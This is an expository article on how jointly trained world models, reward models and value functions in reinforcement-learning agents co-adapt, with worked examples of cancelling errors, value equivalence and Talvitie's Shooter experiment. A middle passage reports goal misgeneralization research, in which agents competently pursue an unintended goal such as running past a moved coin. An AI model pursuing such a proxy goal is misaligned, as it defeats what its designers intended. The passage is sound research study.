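# Co-adaptation of World Models and Value Functions Trained Together

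## What world models and value functions do, and how they are trained together

Co-adaptation occurs when parts of a machine-learning system train together and become fitted to each other's particular outputs, so that each works worse when the others are replaced. It becomes a practical problem in agents with both a world model, which predicts the consequences of actions, and a value function, which predicts future reward. If the two learn at the same time through shared layers, a bad decision can come from either one or only from their combination, and an engineer who inspects one part alone may blame the wrong one.

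Such agents learn by reinforcement learning. The agent repeatedly receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward, but is never told the correct action. It aims for a high return, which *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) defines as the sum of all later rewards, with a discount factor γ (between 0 and 1) that shrinks rewards more the later they arrive. One of Bista's examples is a drone that provides wireless coverage. Hovering over a crowd of users earns a high reward now, but when the battery is low, a detour to a charging station can bring a higher return. A policy is the rule that maps situations to actions. A value function estimates the return to expect from a situation, so a good one would rate the detour above hovering even though hovering earns more immediate reward.

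### One decision, from observation to action

Model-based agents have a separate module for predicting what comes next, while some other agents learn a policy or a value function directly from experience without one. *TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) describes a model-based agent, tested on 104 simulated control tasks, whose parts are typical. An encoder *h* turns the observation into a latent state *z*, a vector of numbers that all the other parts work on. A dynamics model *d* takes a latent state and an action and outputs the next latent state. A reward model *R* predicts the immediate reward, and a value head *Q* predicts the discounted return from that point on. A small policy network proposes promising actions. The planner is a search procedure with no learned weights of its own.

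The encoder, dynamics model and reward model make up the world model. (Hansen and colleagues use the term more loosely and train the value head as part of it.)

At each time step the encoder converts the current observation into a latent state. The planner then draws many candidate action sequences, each *H* steps long, some of them from the policy network. For every candidate the dynamics model runs forward from the current latent state, feeding each prediction back in as the next input, which gives an imagined future without any contact with the real environment. The planner scores that future as

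R(z₀, a₀) + γR(z₁, a₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹R(z_H₋₁, a_H₋₁) + γᴴQ(z_H, a_H).

The planner shifts its sampling towards the action sequences that scored well and repeats this a fixed number of times. It then executes only the first action of the resulting sequence and plans again from the next observation.

Suppose a robot that has to reach a charger stands at a fork in a corridor and plans three steps ahead with γ = 0.9. For the left branch, the reward model predicts zero reward along the way and the value head gives the end point a value of 10, so the score is 0.729 × 10 = 7.29. For the right branch, the reward model predicts a reward of 1 on the first step and the value head gives the end point a value of 6, so the score is 1 + 0.729 × 6 = 5.37. The robot goes left. The left branch's whole score came from one call to the value head, which evaluated a latent state that the dynamics model had predicted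 three steps ahead rather than a real situation.

Some planners do not use a value head. PlaNet, an earlier agent used as an illustration in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022), scores plans by adding up predicted rewards over a fixed number of steps. This leaves one fewer module that could cause errors, but the score ignores any rewards after those steps.

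### Losses, gradients and the stop-gradient

A loss is a number that measures how far an output is from its target, such as the squared difference between a predicted and an observed return. The gradient of the loss describes how much a slight change in each of the network's weights would change the loss, and training moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers it. Backpropagation computes the gradient by starting at the loss and working backwards through every module that contributed to the output.

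Suppose a predicted value *v* comes from encoding an observation, applying the dynamics model once to get *z′*, and then applying the value head. With a squared loss *L* = (*v* − target)², the chain rule gives the gradient for the dynamics model's weights θ as

∂L/∂θ = 2(v − target) × ∂v/∂z′ × ∂z′/∂θ.

The middle factor is the slope of the value head, so the correction that reaches the dynamics model depends on the value head's current parameters. If the value head's output hardly changes with some feature of *z′*, such as a door's position, this loss barely corrects the dynamics model's errors about that feature, however large they are. The same gradient then passes back into the encoder.

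When several losses train one encoder, their gradients add up. In the world model that *JEDI* (2026) introduces, gradients from the dynamics loss and the reward loss both update the encoder directly. Gradients from different losses can conflict. *A New Perspective on Transformers in Online Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2025) compares using separate networks for the policy and the value function with using a shared one. When both updated the shared network, gradients grew to extreme values and learning collapsed, which the paper attributes to conflicting gradients. When only the policy updated it, the agent performed about as well as with separate networks.

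A stop-gradient does that kind of blocking. It passes a module's output forward unchanged but treats it as a constant during the backward pass, so no training signal gets through. Unlike freezing the module, this still allows it to learn from other losses.

Researchers often use a stop-gradient to treat a target as fixed when computing gradients. In TD-MPC2, the dynamics model predicts the encoding of the next observation, and the same encoder that produces the model's input also produces this target. Without a stop-gradient on the target, the encoder could lower the prediction loss by making its outputs easier to predict, in the extreme case by mapping every observation to the same vector. *Generalizable Robotic Insertion with World Models* (2026) also uses a stop-gradient, for robots that fit parts together.

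A stop-gradient also lets researchers measure what latent states contain without affecting how the model learns them. *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling* (2026) trains a decoder to reconstruct future camera images from latent states, and stops the gradient so that only the decoder's weights change. The quality of the images shows how much visual information the decoder can recover from the latent states, but not whether the rest of the agent uses that information.

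### Three ways to train the parts

The older approach trains one module at a time. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) built an agent for a car-racing game this way in *World Models*. They first recorded 10,000 runs of random driving and used them to train a vision module with about 4.3 million weights, which compressed each frame into 32 numbers and could rebuild the picture from them. They then trained a recurrent network (one that carries a memory from step to step) with 422,368 weights to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones and the action. Finally, they trained a controller with only 867 weights to turn the compressed frame and the recurrent network's memory into steering, acceleration and braking.

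Ha and Schmidhuber trained only the controller on the reward. They used an evolution strategy, which tries variants of the controller and moves towards the better ones, so no gradient ran from the reward back into the vision or prediction modules. The agent had no value head. They note that they could have trained the vision and prediction modules end to end, but found separate training more practical. Each module took less than an hour to train on one graphics processor.

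This makes it fairly easy to tell what each part contributes. The full agent averaged 906 points over 100 tracks, enough to count as solving the game, while a controller that used only the vision module averaged 632. Some of that gap may reflect the size of the controller rather than the missing predictions, since adding a hidden layer to the vision-only controller raised its average to 788. But none of the gap comes from the vision module having adapted to one of the controllers.

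Training the model first also makes it easy, to some extent, to tell which part caused a failure. In a second game, where the player dodges fireballs, Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the learned model's predictions. When they set the model to be nearly deterministic, its monsters never fired. The controller survived 2,086 time steps on average inside the model but 193 in the real game, about the same as random play. With more randomness in the predictions, it survived 918 inside the model and 1,092 in the real game. In the nearly deterministic case, the controller had adapted to the model's mistakes, but the model could not adapt to the controller because its training had finished before the controller's began.

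Staged training produces a representation learned without regard to the task. In the fireball game, the vision module did not reliably preserve the number of monsters, which matters to a player. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes that staged training often improves stability and interpretability, while joint training lets the parts "co-adapt" and can yield compact representations suited to the behaviour. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the later Dreamer agents merge vision and memory into one jointly trained model.

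Joint training can keep a separate loss for each module. Hansen and colleagues minimise a sum of three terms at every step of an imagined sequence:

‖z′ − sg(h(s′))‖² + CE(r̂, r) + CE(q̂, q).

The first term compares the predicted latent state with the encoding of the actual next observation, *s′*, and sg marks the stop-gradient. The other terms compare predicted reward with observed reward, and predicted value with a value target, using cross-entropy (CE), which measures the mismatch between a predicted distribution and its target. Minimizing the sum trains the encoder, dynamics model, reward model and value head together. The policy network has a separate loss that updates only its own weights.

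Of the three training targets, only the reward target comes wholly from the environment. The latent and value targets depend partly on the agent's own networks. The latent target is the output of an encoder that is itself still changing, so a small error means that the dynamics model matches the encoder, but not necessarily the environment. The value target is the observed reward plus γ times the output of a slowly updated copy of the value head, evaluated at the next latent state and at an action from the policy network.

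People accept this because it tends to work. In one comparison in *Rethinking Representations for World-Action Modeling*, adding only a world-prediction loss to a robot policy, with the architecture unchanged, modestly raised its success rate, from 68.40% to 71.00% in clean scenes and from 68.55% to 71.54% in randomised ones.

One can go further by dropping the latent target and training the encoder, dynamics model and value head together on the accuracy of the final values. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, credit the idea to the predictron, a system whose internal transitions need not match real states as long as the accumulated reward matches the true expected value. Their own system, MuZero, adds reward and policy predictions to the loss but still has no target for the states. Such training aims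 for value equivalence. Grimm (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, calls two models value equivalent, with respect to a set of policies and functions, if they yield the same Bellman updates, meaning the same results for "reward now plus discounted value of what comes next". The values from a dynamics model trained only in this way can be wrong, but there is no agreed standard for judging its states.

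### Wrong prediction or wrong valuation

In the fork example, the robot might go left even though the charger is on the right and the left branch leads to a storeroom. The dynamics model may have wrongly predicted that the left branch ends at the charger, which the value head correctly scored at 10. Or the dynamics model may have correctly predicted the storeroom, and the value head wrongly scored it at 10. The plan's score is 7.29 in both cases, and the robot takes the same steps.

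The robots need different repairs, though, because the first has to learn the building and the second has to learn what to aim for. Mixing up the repairs can waste effort or even do harm. Ngo and colleagues argue that if the reward model is biased, improving the transition model could make the agent plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

AI safety researchers make a related distinction between two kinds of failure in unfamiliar conditions. In a capability failure the agent acts incompetently, while in goal misgeneralization it competently pursues a goal other than the intended one. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) say that capabilities roughly correspond to understanding the environment's dynamics, and goals to understanding its reward function. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds that a failure counts as goal misgeneralization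 only if the agent is also capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting.

The word "roughly" matters there because both definitions are about the behaviour of a whole agent. A robot whose dynamics model confuses one storeroom with the charging room would walk smoothly, avoid obstacles and arrive at the same wrong door every time. To an observer, it would seem to want to reach the storeroom, even though its value head is fine.

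An agent's value function can also be a poor guide to what the agent will pursue. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a platform game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent mostly ignored it and ran to the end. Its value function gave high scores to the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible, with a peak just before the final wall. They then made the wall permeable. An agent that followed its value function should have stopped before the wall or turned back, but this one ran through it in all 114 cases. The policy and the value function had learned different proxies for the coin from the same rewards. This agent had no dynamics model and no planner consulting the value function at each step, so the result may not carry over to an agent like TD-MPC2.

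A value function also reveals little about expected consequences, at least when the agent has trained on a single reward. In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) give the example of a maze with one goal, where the best achievable value of a square is γ to the power of its distance from the goal. Two squares at equal distance have equal values, so you cannot tell from the values which of them a move leads to. But Letcher and colleagues prove that exact values for a rich enough set of goals determine the dynamics uniquely. In a small four-room world, they recovered the dynamics almost perfectly with 1 goal when moves were deterministic, 4 when wind disturbed them and 20 when the world included random teleporting.

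Joint training makes errors in individual modules harder to identify. In the 2018 agent, each module met a fixed standard before the next one existed, so a researcher can test it against that standard. In a jointly trained agent, the value loss also helps train the dynamics model, and the meaning of the latent state depends entirely on how the modules around it use it. The value loss constrains the modules' combined output, which can be right even when two modules make errors that cancel out (error compensation). *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* defines model error as a gap between model and environment, judged by its effect on planning rather than by statistical fit. By that definition, the size of a dynamics model's error depends on the planner and the value head it uses.

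Inspection can reveal only so much, so researchers also intervene. They can freeze one module's weights while the others keep training, or retrain one module while the others stay fixed. They can also replace a module with a correct or differently trained one, leave the rest unchanged, and measure how performance changes.

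## How two wrong modules can give a right prediction

Suppose a latent state is a single number z, and its true value is also z. An action leads to state 10, but a jointly trained agent's dynamics model predicts state 12. The agent's value head is also wrong, because it computes z − 2 instead of z. The predicted value is then 12 − 2 = 10, which is correct.

An engineer who finds only one of the faults and repairs it makes the prediction worse:

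| Dynamics model | Value head | Predicted value | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| learned (predicts 12) | learned (z − 2) | 10 | 0 |
| corrected (predicts 10) | learned (z − 2) | 8 | −2 |
| learned (predicts 12) | corrected (z) | 12 | +2 |
| corrected (predicts 10) | corrected (z) | 10 | 0 |

Either repair alone causes an error of 2, but making both brings the error back to 0. This is an interaction effect, because the effect of one repair depends on whether the engineer has made the other.

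### Why training leaves both errors in place

Write g for the dynamics model, with weights θ, and v for the value head, with weights w. If y is the correct value, the loss is

L = (v(g(z)) − y)² / 2.

Let e = v(g(z)) − y be the residual, the amount by which the combined output misses the target. With z′ = g(z), the chain rule gives the value head's gradient and, as before, the dynamics model's:

∂L/∂w = e × ∂v/∂w

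∂L/∂θ = e × ∂v/∂z′ × ∂g/∂θ.

The residual e multiplies both gradients. When the combined output is right, e is 0, so a faulty pair of modules has the same loss as a correct pair, and neither module gets any correction, however wrong it is.

Joint training can create the second error. Suppose the value head computes z − b and starts out correct, with b = 0, while the dynamics model predicts p = 14. The residual e = p − b − 10 is then 4. The gradient is e for p and −e for b, so every small step lowers p and raises b by the same amount. Training stops at p = 12 and b = 2. The dynamics model's error has fallen from 4 to 2, and the value head now has an error that cancels the remaining 2.

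The correction is split evenly between the two modules only because the value head has a slope of 1. That slope scales the dynamics model's gradient but not the gradient for b. If the slope were 0.1, with the same step size for both modules, changes to the dynamics model would make up about 1% of the correction and changes to b the other 99%. More data would not necessarily fix the modules, because if the dynamics model overshoots by 2 everywhere, a value head that subtracts 2 still predicts the right value everywhere.

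### Training the value head on real states

In practice, value heads usually also learn from real observations. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) describes MuZero's loss as including a value prediction for the current observation, which is encoded without any step of the dynamics model.

Suppose the encoder correctly maps the real next state to 10. The value head z − b should then output 10 for that state, but with b = 2 it outputs 8. Training on this error moves b back to 0. The dynamics model's predicted state of 12 then gets a value of 12, and training on the error that reappears moves the prediction down to 10. A value head of the form z − b therefore cannot compensate for the dynamics model's error. A general straight line could, by outputting 10 everywhere, unless a second real state has a different value.

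This assumes the dynamics model can predict 10. If it has too few weights to do better than 12, and the two value losses count equally, the best offset is b = 1. The value head then outputs 11 for the predicted state and 9 for the real one, so it still partly compensates for the dynamics model's error.

A flexible value head, such as a neural network, can more easily output 10 at z = 12 while still outputting z at every real state, as long as the encoder maps no real state to 12. If the encoder mapped a real state worth 12 to that point, the targets of 12 and 10 would conflict.

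Voelcker, Liao and colleagues (2022), in *Value Gradient weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found a gap of this kind in a task where the agent swings a pendulum upright. They trained dynamics models to predict next states with the same value as the real ones, using a series of value functions saved while a separate agent trained. A small neural network matched the values given by the first value function, but it did so by predicting states that the pendulum could never reach and on which the value function had not been trained. When they switched to the next saved value function, the network's error grew rapidly. A linear dynamics model stayed stable throughout.

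The value functions in this experiment did not adapt to the dynamics model, so the errors did not compensate for each other in both directions. But the experiment shows that a flexible module can find wrong predictions that still score correctly, and that these may no longer score correctly if the other module changes slightly. Voelcker and colleagues also show that a value loss only loosely constrains predictions close to the real state. To a first approximation, it penalises prediction errors only along the direction in which value changes fastest. If a state has four numbers, the prediction can drift in the three remaining directions without increasing the loss, to the same approximation.

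### Tying predicted latents to encoded ones

MuZero's dynamics model often predicts latent states in regions where the encoder puts no real ones. De Vries and colleagues trained MuZero agents on MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill, and plotted the latent states. For one sequence of actions, they first encoded every real observation, then encoded only the starting observation and let the dynamics model predict the later states. The predicted path should have overlapped the encoded one, but it ran through a completely different region, and they saw this repeatedly across experiments. Their explanation is that no term in MuZero's loss keeps the two paths together.

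They therefore added a consistency loss, which penalises the squared distance between the predicted latent state and the encoding of the real observation at that step. As in TD-MPC2's latent loss, a stop-gradient keeps the target encodings from moving towards the predictions. In the numerical example, the penalty is (12 − 10)² = 4 whatever the value head outputs, so a value head that cancels the model's error no longer brings the total loss to 0. *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024) describes this kind of consistency loss and a loss for reconstructing the observation as improvements proposed since MuZero.

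The extra term did not help on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole and gets frequent rewards. On MountainCar, where rewards are rare, agents learned faster with it but reached the same final performance. De Vries and colleagues also tested how trained agents performed when they could see the real state only once every so many steps. All of them coped with gaps of up to 10 steps, but only one agent, which had the consistency term and a four-number latent state, still solved the task with gaps of 200. They ran that test only once, so the result is weak evidence.

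Researchers have also not settled how necessary the consistency term is. Voelcker, Ahmadian and colleagues (2023), in *λ-models*, found that without it, a value-based loss for the dynamics model diverged completely in higher-dimensional control tasks. Voelcker, Pedan and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models*, report that the same kind of loss is stable on its own, although they still needed the term to make any progress on simulated humanoids.

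Even with the consistency loss, if the dynamics model never quite matches the encodings, the value head can still adapt to the remaining error. Random outcomes cause a different problem. Suppose an action leads to state 8 or state 12 with equal probability, both worth 4, while a state at 10 would be worth 0. A deterministic dynamics model minimises the squared distance by predicting the average, 10, but the correct expected value is 4. If the encoder maps no real state to 10, a flexible value head can output 4 there, compensating for an error that the consistency loss introduced. Voelcker and colleagues pointed out in a 2025 paper that the consistency loss and the value loss have the same best prediction only if the value function is affine in the latent state, meaning a weighted sum of its numbers plus a constant.

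In *Towards General-Purpose Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Fujimoto, D'Oro and colleagues (2025) present MR.Q, an agent that learns its latent states by predicting rewards and future latents. They train the value function separately, so the value loss does not shape the encoder. To keep the encoder from making its outputs trivial, they compute the target latents with a copy of the encoder that they update only periodically.

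For a simplified linear version of this set-up, Fujimoto and colleagues prove an upper bound on the value error that depends on the errors in the reward and dynamics predictions. If both predictions are exact, the values are exact. But a value error of zero doesn't show that either module is right, since the pair that predicts 12 and subtracts 2 also has no value error.

### Modules that fail together without an error in either

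A replacement can also fail because two correct modules encode the same information differently. Take an encoder h, a dynamics model g and a value head v, and let T be any invertible map on latent states, meaning one that another map, T⁻¹, can undo. Now change all three modules:

h′(s) = T(h(s))

g′(z, a) = T(g(T⁻¹(z), a))

v′(z) = v(T⁻¹(z)).

Each T⁻¹ cancels the T before it, so

v′(g′(h′(s), a)) = v(g(h(s), a))

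for every observation s and action a. The same cancellation works over any number of steps. A loss on the predicted values therefore cannot favour one version over the other.

For instance, suppose T doubles every latent state z. The original encoder maps a state worth 10 to z = 10, and its value head outputs z. The new encoder maps the same state to z = 20, and its value head outputs z/2. Both pairs correctly predict 10. But the original value head outputs 20 when paired with the new encoder, and the new value head outputs 5 when paired with the original encoder. Both errors come from mismatched coordinates, so no individual module needs repair.

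A consistency loss does not determine which coordinates the agent will use, because some changes of coordinates, such as rotating the latent space, preserve all distances and leave the loss unchanged. In *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) prove how much freedom remains in an idealised case where the true state evolves linearly with Gaussian noise and the encoder's outputs must follow a standard Gaussian distribution. If the data contain enough predictable structure and enough variation in the actions, every encoder and dynamics model that minimises the prediction loss matches the true state and its average dynamics, up to one shared rotation or reflection Q, and every Q gives the same minimum loss. Two training runs could therefore each learn the world perfectly but with a different Q, which would make the parts of one incompatible with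 the parts of the other.

Rotating the latent space does no harm as long as the world model and value head come from the same training run. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026), which studies a similar training method without actions, shows that planning in the learned latent space can work as well as planning in the true one. *DSReg* (2026) adds a training term meant to remove the rotation, so that each latent number corresponds to one variable of the world. Even then, the order and signs of the numbers remain arbitrary, so a value head from another run could receive a position in the input where it was trained to receive a velocity.

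In *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) measured how poorly separately trained modules work together, using controllers (which choose actions) instead of value heads. They joined encoders and controllers from different agents trained on a car-racing game. Even when both agents had trained on the same green background and differed only in their random seeds, the combined agents averaged 175 points. The researchers then ran matching pairs of images through the two encoders and used the outputs to fit an affine map from one latent space to the other. With this map between encoder and controller, the average rose to 822, comparable to agents trained as a whole. In *R3L* (2024), directly joining separately trained encoders and controllers also failed.

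Since neither module's weights changed, nearly all of the failure on the racing game must have come from coordinate mismatch. The map worked less well on LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft. It raised the average score from −413 to 19 in one setting, but agents trained as a whole averaged 221. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that even a slight misalignment causes crashes in this game. The remaining gap could also come from co-adaptation that an affine map cannot undo, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

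Such a map is a useful check before blaming a module for a failed swap, though it does not always give a clear answer. If a dynamics model overshoots by exactly 2 everywhere, its predictions are the right states in shifted coordinates, and subtracting 2 corrects them all. But if it predicts 12 both when the next state is 10 and when it is 7, no map can recover the correct state from the prediction. MuZero's predicted latents occupy a separate region from its encoded states, but you can't tell from the distance alone whether the dynamics model has lost information or only uses a different code.

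### Value equivalence

So far, a correct next state has served as the standard for the dynamics model. Value equivalence asks only for matching Bellman updates. Formally, a model m̃ consists of predicted rewards and predicted transitions. For a policy π and any function v that assigns numbers to states, the Bellman operator computes

T_π v(s) = E[r(s, A) + γv(S′)],

where the policy picks the action A and the environment determines the next state S′. Write T̃_π for the same calculation with the model's rewards and transitions. Given a class of candidate models M, a set of policies Π and a set of functions V, the value-equivalent models are

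M(Π, V) = { m̃ ∈ M : T̃_π v = T_π v for all π ∈ Π and v ∈ V }.

The same function v appears on both sides, so the dynamics model in the opening example does not qualify. The learned value head, z − 2, gives 10 for the model's output and 8 for the environment's, while the correct value head gives 12 and 10.

This is easy to miss, because agents such as MuZero are often described as learning value-equivalent models. Voelcker and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, compare two losses that differ on this point. IterVAML, which updates only the dynamics model, compares the value head's output at the predicted state with its output at the real next state. In the example that gives (10 − 8)² = 4, so it detects the error. MuZero's loss updates both modules and compares the output at the predicted state with a separate target, built from real rewards and later value estimates. If that target is correct,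 the loss is (10 − 10)² = 0. Only the additional value losses on encoded real states can then expose the fault. (Both losses can also be biased when they rely on random samples.)

Each pair of a policy and a function adds equations that the model has to satisfy. Removing a policy or function removes equations, so every acceptable model stays acceptable, and others may become acceptable. For example, if the only function in V gives two rooms the same value, an acceptable model can predict one room when the agent would actually enter the other. Adding a function that gives the rooms different values would make that model unacceptable.

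Grimm puts a limit on the remaining freedom when the rewards are known. With |S| states, |A| actions, m independent policies and k independent functions, the set of acceptable transition models has at most

|S| × (|S||A| − mk)

dimensions. A world with 10 states and 4 actions has 360 free transition probabilities to begin with. Four policies and five functions leave at most 200, and four policies and ten functions leave none, so only the true model remains. With a single policy, even ten functions leave a bound of 300.

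### Proper value equivalence

Matching every possible function is stricter than planning requires. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Proper Value Equivalence*, ask only that each policy have the right value function in the end:

M^∞(Π) = { m̃ ∈ M : ṽ_π = v_π for all π ∈ Π }.

Here v_π is the policy's true value function, and ṽ_π is the one it would have if the world behaved as the model predicts. The definition no longer requires choosing a set of functions. It amounts to testing each policy only with its own true value function, so it imposes fewer equations and more models satisfy them.

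Errors can also cancel inside the world model. Suppose that in the real environment an action gives no reward and leads to a state worth 10. With γ = 0.9, the action's value is 9. A model that predicts a reward of 1.8 and a next state worth 8 also gives 1.8 + 0.9 × 8 = 9. Grimm and colleagues found transition errors that cancel in a small world with four rooms. One of their models predicted many diagonal moves that the real environment does not allow, yet every policy had the same value in the model as in the environment.

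Such a model is wrong about where the agent will go, but it is still a sound basis for choosing actions. Grimm and colleagues prove that if a model gives the right values for all deterministic policies, any policy that is optimal in the model is also optimal in the environment. The model can ignore details that never affect value, such as the background of an image. But if the model may be wrong about the value of even one deterministic policy, the guarantee no longer holds, since that policy might be the only optimal one.

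Practical agents enforce far less than this. Under some simplifying assumptions, Grimm and colleagues show that minimising MuZero's loss also minimises a proper value equivalence error, but only for the policy that collected the data. They tried to cover more policies by storing past ones with their value functions and adding a loss for them, which gave a small but significant improvement across 57 Atari games.

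## The Shooter game: a correct reward model fails with a flawed dynamics model

A reward model can be correct in every situation an agent will meet and still make the agent play badly. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) showed this with Shooter, a simplified video game. A spaceship moves left and right at the bottom of the screen and fires bullets up at three targets. The agent loses 1 point for each shot and earns 10 for hitting a target, or 20 for hitting the middle of it (the bullseye). The target then explodes, and the explosion's appearance shows how many points the agent earned.

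The agent has a dynamics model and a reward model but no value head. To judge an action, the planner simulates it in the dynamics model, continues with random actions, and adds up the discounted rewards that the reward model predicts. It runs 50 of these 20-step rollouts for each action and picks the action with the highest average total. That average, which depends on both models, is the agent's value estimate. Both models work directly on screen pixels, so a coordinate mismatch can't explain their failures.

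### A screen that never occurs

The dynamics model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small window of the current screen, centred on that pixel. A window 7 pixels wide and 7 high is enough to predict every pixel perfectly. A 7 × 5 window reaches only two rows below its centre, so for some of a target's pixels it doesn't include the bullet that is about to hit. The model gets those pixels wrong and draws a malformed explosion that never appears in the real game.

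Neither real data nor the rules of the game determine what reward the reward model should give this malformed screen, because both cover only screens that the game can produce. One reward model could give it 0 and another could give it 20, and both could be perfectly accurate on every screen in the game.

Predicting a reward of 20 for the malformed explosion is useful for planning if this dynamics model generates it when the real game would show a bullseye hit. A different dynamics model might generate the same pixels after a miss, in which case 20 would be a bad prediction. So the right reward depends on which dynamics model produced the screen. The reward model can still be right about every real screen, unlike the value head in the earlier example of two errors that cancel, which was wrong about real states.

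### Two bounds on the value error

Talvitie compares two upper bounds on the error in the planner's value estimate. Run the same actions in the game and in the dynamics model, and let s be the real state and z the imagined state at the same step. R is the true reward, R̂ the predicted one, M the largest possible reward and T the rollout depth. P̂(s′ | z, a) is the probability that the dynamics model, starting from z, gives to the real next state s′. One form of the usual bound (Theorem 4) is

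value error ≤ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ E|R(s, a) − R̂(s, a)| + 2M Σₜ γᵗ E[1 − P̂(s′ | z, a)],

where the first sum runs from t = 1 to T and the second stops at T − 1. It adds the reward model's error on real states to the dynamics model's error. This fits the common practice of training each module to be accurate by itself. But it treats every wrong imagined state as a disaster, even if the reward model gives that state a sensible reward.

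The other bound (Theorem 5) is

value error ≤ Σₜ γᵗ⁻¹ E|R(s, a) − R̂(z, a)|.

The reward model now receives the imagined state, and the bound compares its output with the reward the real game gave at the same step. Talvitie calls the sum of these differences the hallucinated reward error. It has no dynamics term, so the imagined states can be wrong, or even unrelated to the game, as long as the rewards match at each step. It is never larger than the additive bound above (Theorem 6).

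Suppose the second state of a rollout should show a bullseye hit, but the dynamics model always produces the malformed explosion instead and makes no other mistake. With M = 20 and γ = 0.9, and ignoring the penalty for the shot, the additive bound is at least 0.9 × 40 = 36, whatever the reward model does. The hallucinated reward error is 0.9 × 20 = 18 if the reward model assigns the malformed screen a reward of 0, and 0 if it assigns 20. In this example, these are also the actual value errors.

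Researchers still use additive bounds. *On Training in Imagination* (Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2026) derives one to separate the damage from each module. The bound held in all 525 test configurations, but at the median it was about 29 times the real gap on one benchmark and 286 times on the other. The paper measures reward error as the worst case over all states, which assumes that every state has a true reward, and Shooter's malformed screens have none.

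The proof of the tighter bound assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the rollout policy ignores the current state, as random play does. Talvitie (2016), in *Self-Correcting Models for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, uses a coin flip to explain the first assumption. Even a perfect model will often simulate tails when the real coin lands heads, and a step-by-step comparison counts that as an error. If the reward were 1 for heads and 0 for tails, a reward model trained on pairs of simulated and real flips would learn 0.5 for both faces. A policy that depends on the state can cause a similar problem, because it may choose different actions once the real and simulated states differ.

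### Three reward models, three versions of the game

Talvitie compared three reward models:

- The perfect one is a hand-written rule of the kind that someone who knew the game would write. It looks for an explosion at each target's position and gives the matching reward.
- Another learned from real screens and their rewards, which is the standard method.
- The last learned from imagined screens, each paired with the reward that the real game paid at the same step of a parallel rollout.

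Both learned models were linear functions of small pixel patterns and could have represented the perfect rule exactly.

Talvitie also trained the dynamics model in two ways. DAgger-MC, an existing algorithm, trains the model to predict the next real screen from the current real one. Hallucinated DAgger-MC keeps the real next screen as the target but uses the model's own imagined screens as inputs, so the model learns to recover from its mistakes. In each iteration the agent collected 500 training rollouts, updated its models and played a 30-step episode with the resulting policy. Talvitie averaged the scores over 50 trials.

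One version of the game had fixed bullseyes and an adequate 7 × 7 window. In another, the bullseyes moved from side to side. A single screen doesn't show which way a bullseye is moving, so the dynamics model could not predict the bullseyes, although it could in principle predict everything else. The last version had fixed bullseyes but only a 7 × 5 window. With the dynamics model trained on imagined screens, the results were:

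| Version | Perfect rule | Reward learned from real screens | Reward learned from imagined screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 × 7 window | slightly below planning with a perfect model | better than the perfect rule | about as good as planning with a perfect model |
| Moving bullseyes | lowest of the three | better than the perfect rule | best of the three |
| 7 × 5 window | failed | poor | about as good as planning with a perfect model |

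The 7 × 5 case is the most striking. The perfect rule checks for real explosions, which this dynamics model can't produce, so it repeatedly misses the reward when a bullet hits a target in a rollout. In these rollouts, the agent loses a point for shooting and earns nothing.

Even with an adequate window, the reward model trained on real screens beat the perfect rule because its linear function gave sensible rewards to slightly wrong screens. Talvitie calls this coincidental, and standard training does nothing to ensure it.

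A specialised reward model can't make up for every flaw in a dynamics model. When the bullseyes moved, a dynamics model trained on real screens made errors that compounded until the rollouts were useless. Talvitie found in the 2016 paper that a target is unlikely to last more than a few steps in such a model's rollouts. With a reward model trained on those rollouts, the agent beat random play but did much worse than with the more stable dynamics model. If the targets vanish from the imagined screen, the reward model can't predict whether a bullet would have hit one.

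The experiment used one small game and one simple planner. Talvitie picked the best of five learning-rate settings for each approach, though the overall pattern held across a wide range of settings. The experiment therefore shows that a correct reward model can cause a failure, but not how often that happens in larger agents.

### Reading a specialised module

The agent with the 7 × 5 window and the perfect reward rule fails, and judged by accuracy on real screens, the dynamics model is at fault. Widening that model's window restores most of the performance, but so does keeping the window and training the reward model on imagined screens, so the success of either change doesn't show which module was faulty.

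Someone who inspected the successful agent might well wrongly conclude that its reward model was broken or had learned a strange goal, because it predicts reward for a shape that isn't an explosion in the game. Testing the reward model on real screens wouldn't correct this mistake, because the agent's success depends on the reward model's outputs on screens the game never produces. Those outputs only make sense alongside the dynamics model that generates the screens. The experiment also doesn't show how well this reward model would work with a repaired dynamics model. Any repair of a single module carries the risk that the other modules won't work well with the repaired version.

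In Shooter, only the reward model adapted to the other model's behavior. The dynamics model was trained on its own prediction loss, with no signal about whether its mistakes made rewards harder to predict. Talvitie chose this arrangement because it makes full use of the dynamics model's prediction errors and avoids a circular dependence between the modules, but it may miss the best pair of models. Suppose one dynamics model draws almost perfect explosions but makes ordinary hits and bullseyes look identical, while another draws two distinct shapes, neither resembling an explosion. The first has the lower prediction error, but only the second lets a reward model distinguish a reward of 10 from a reward of 20.

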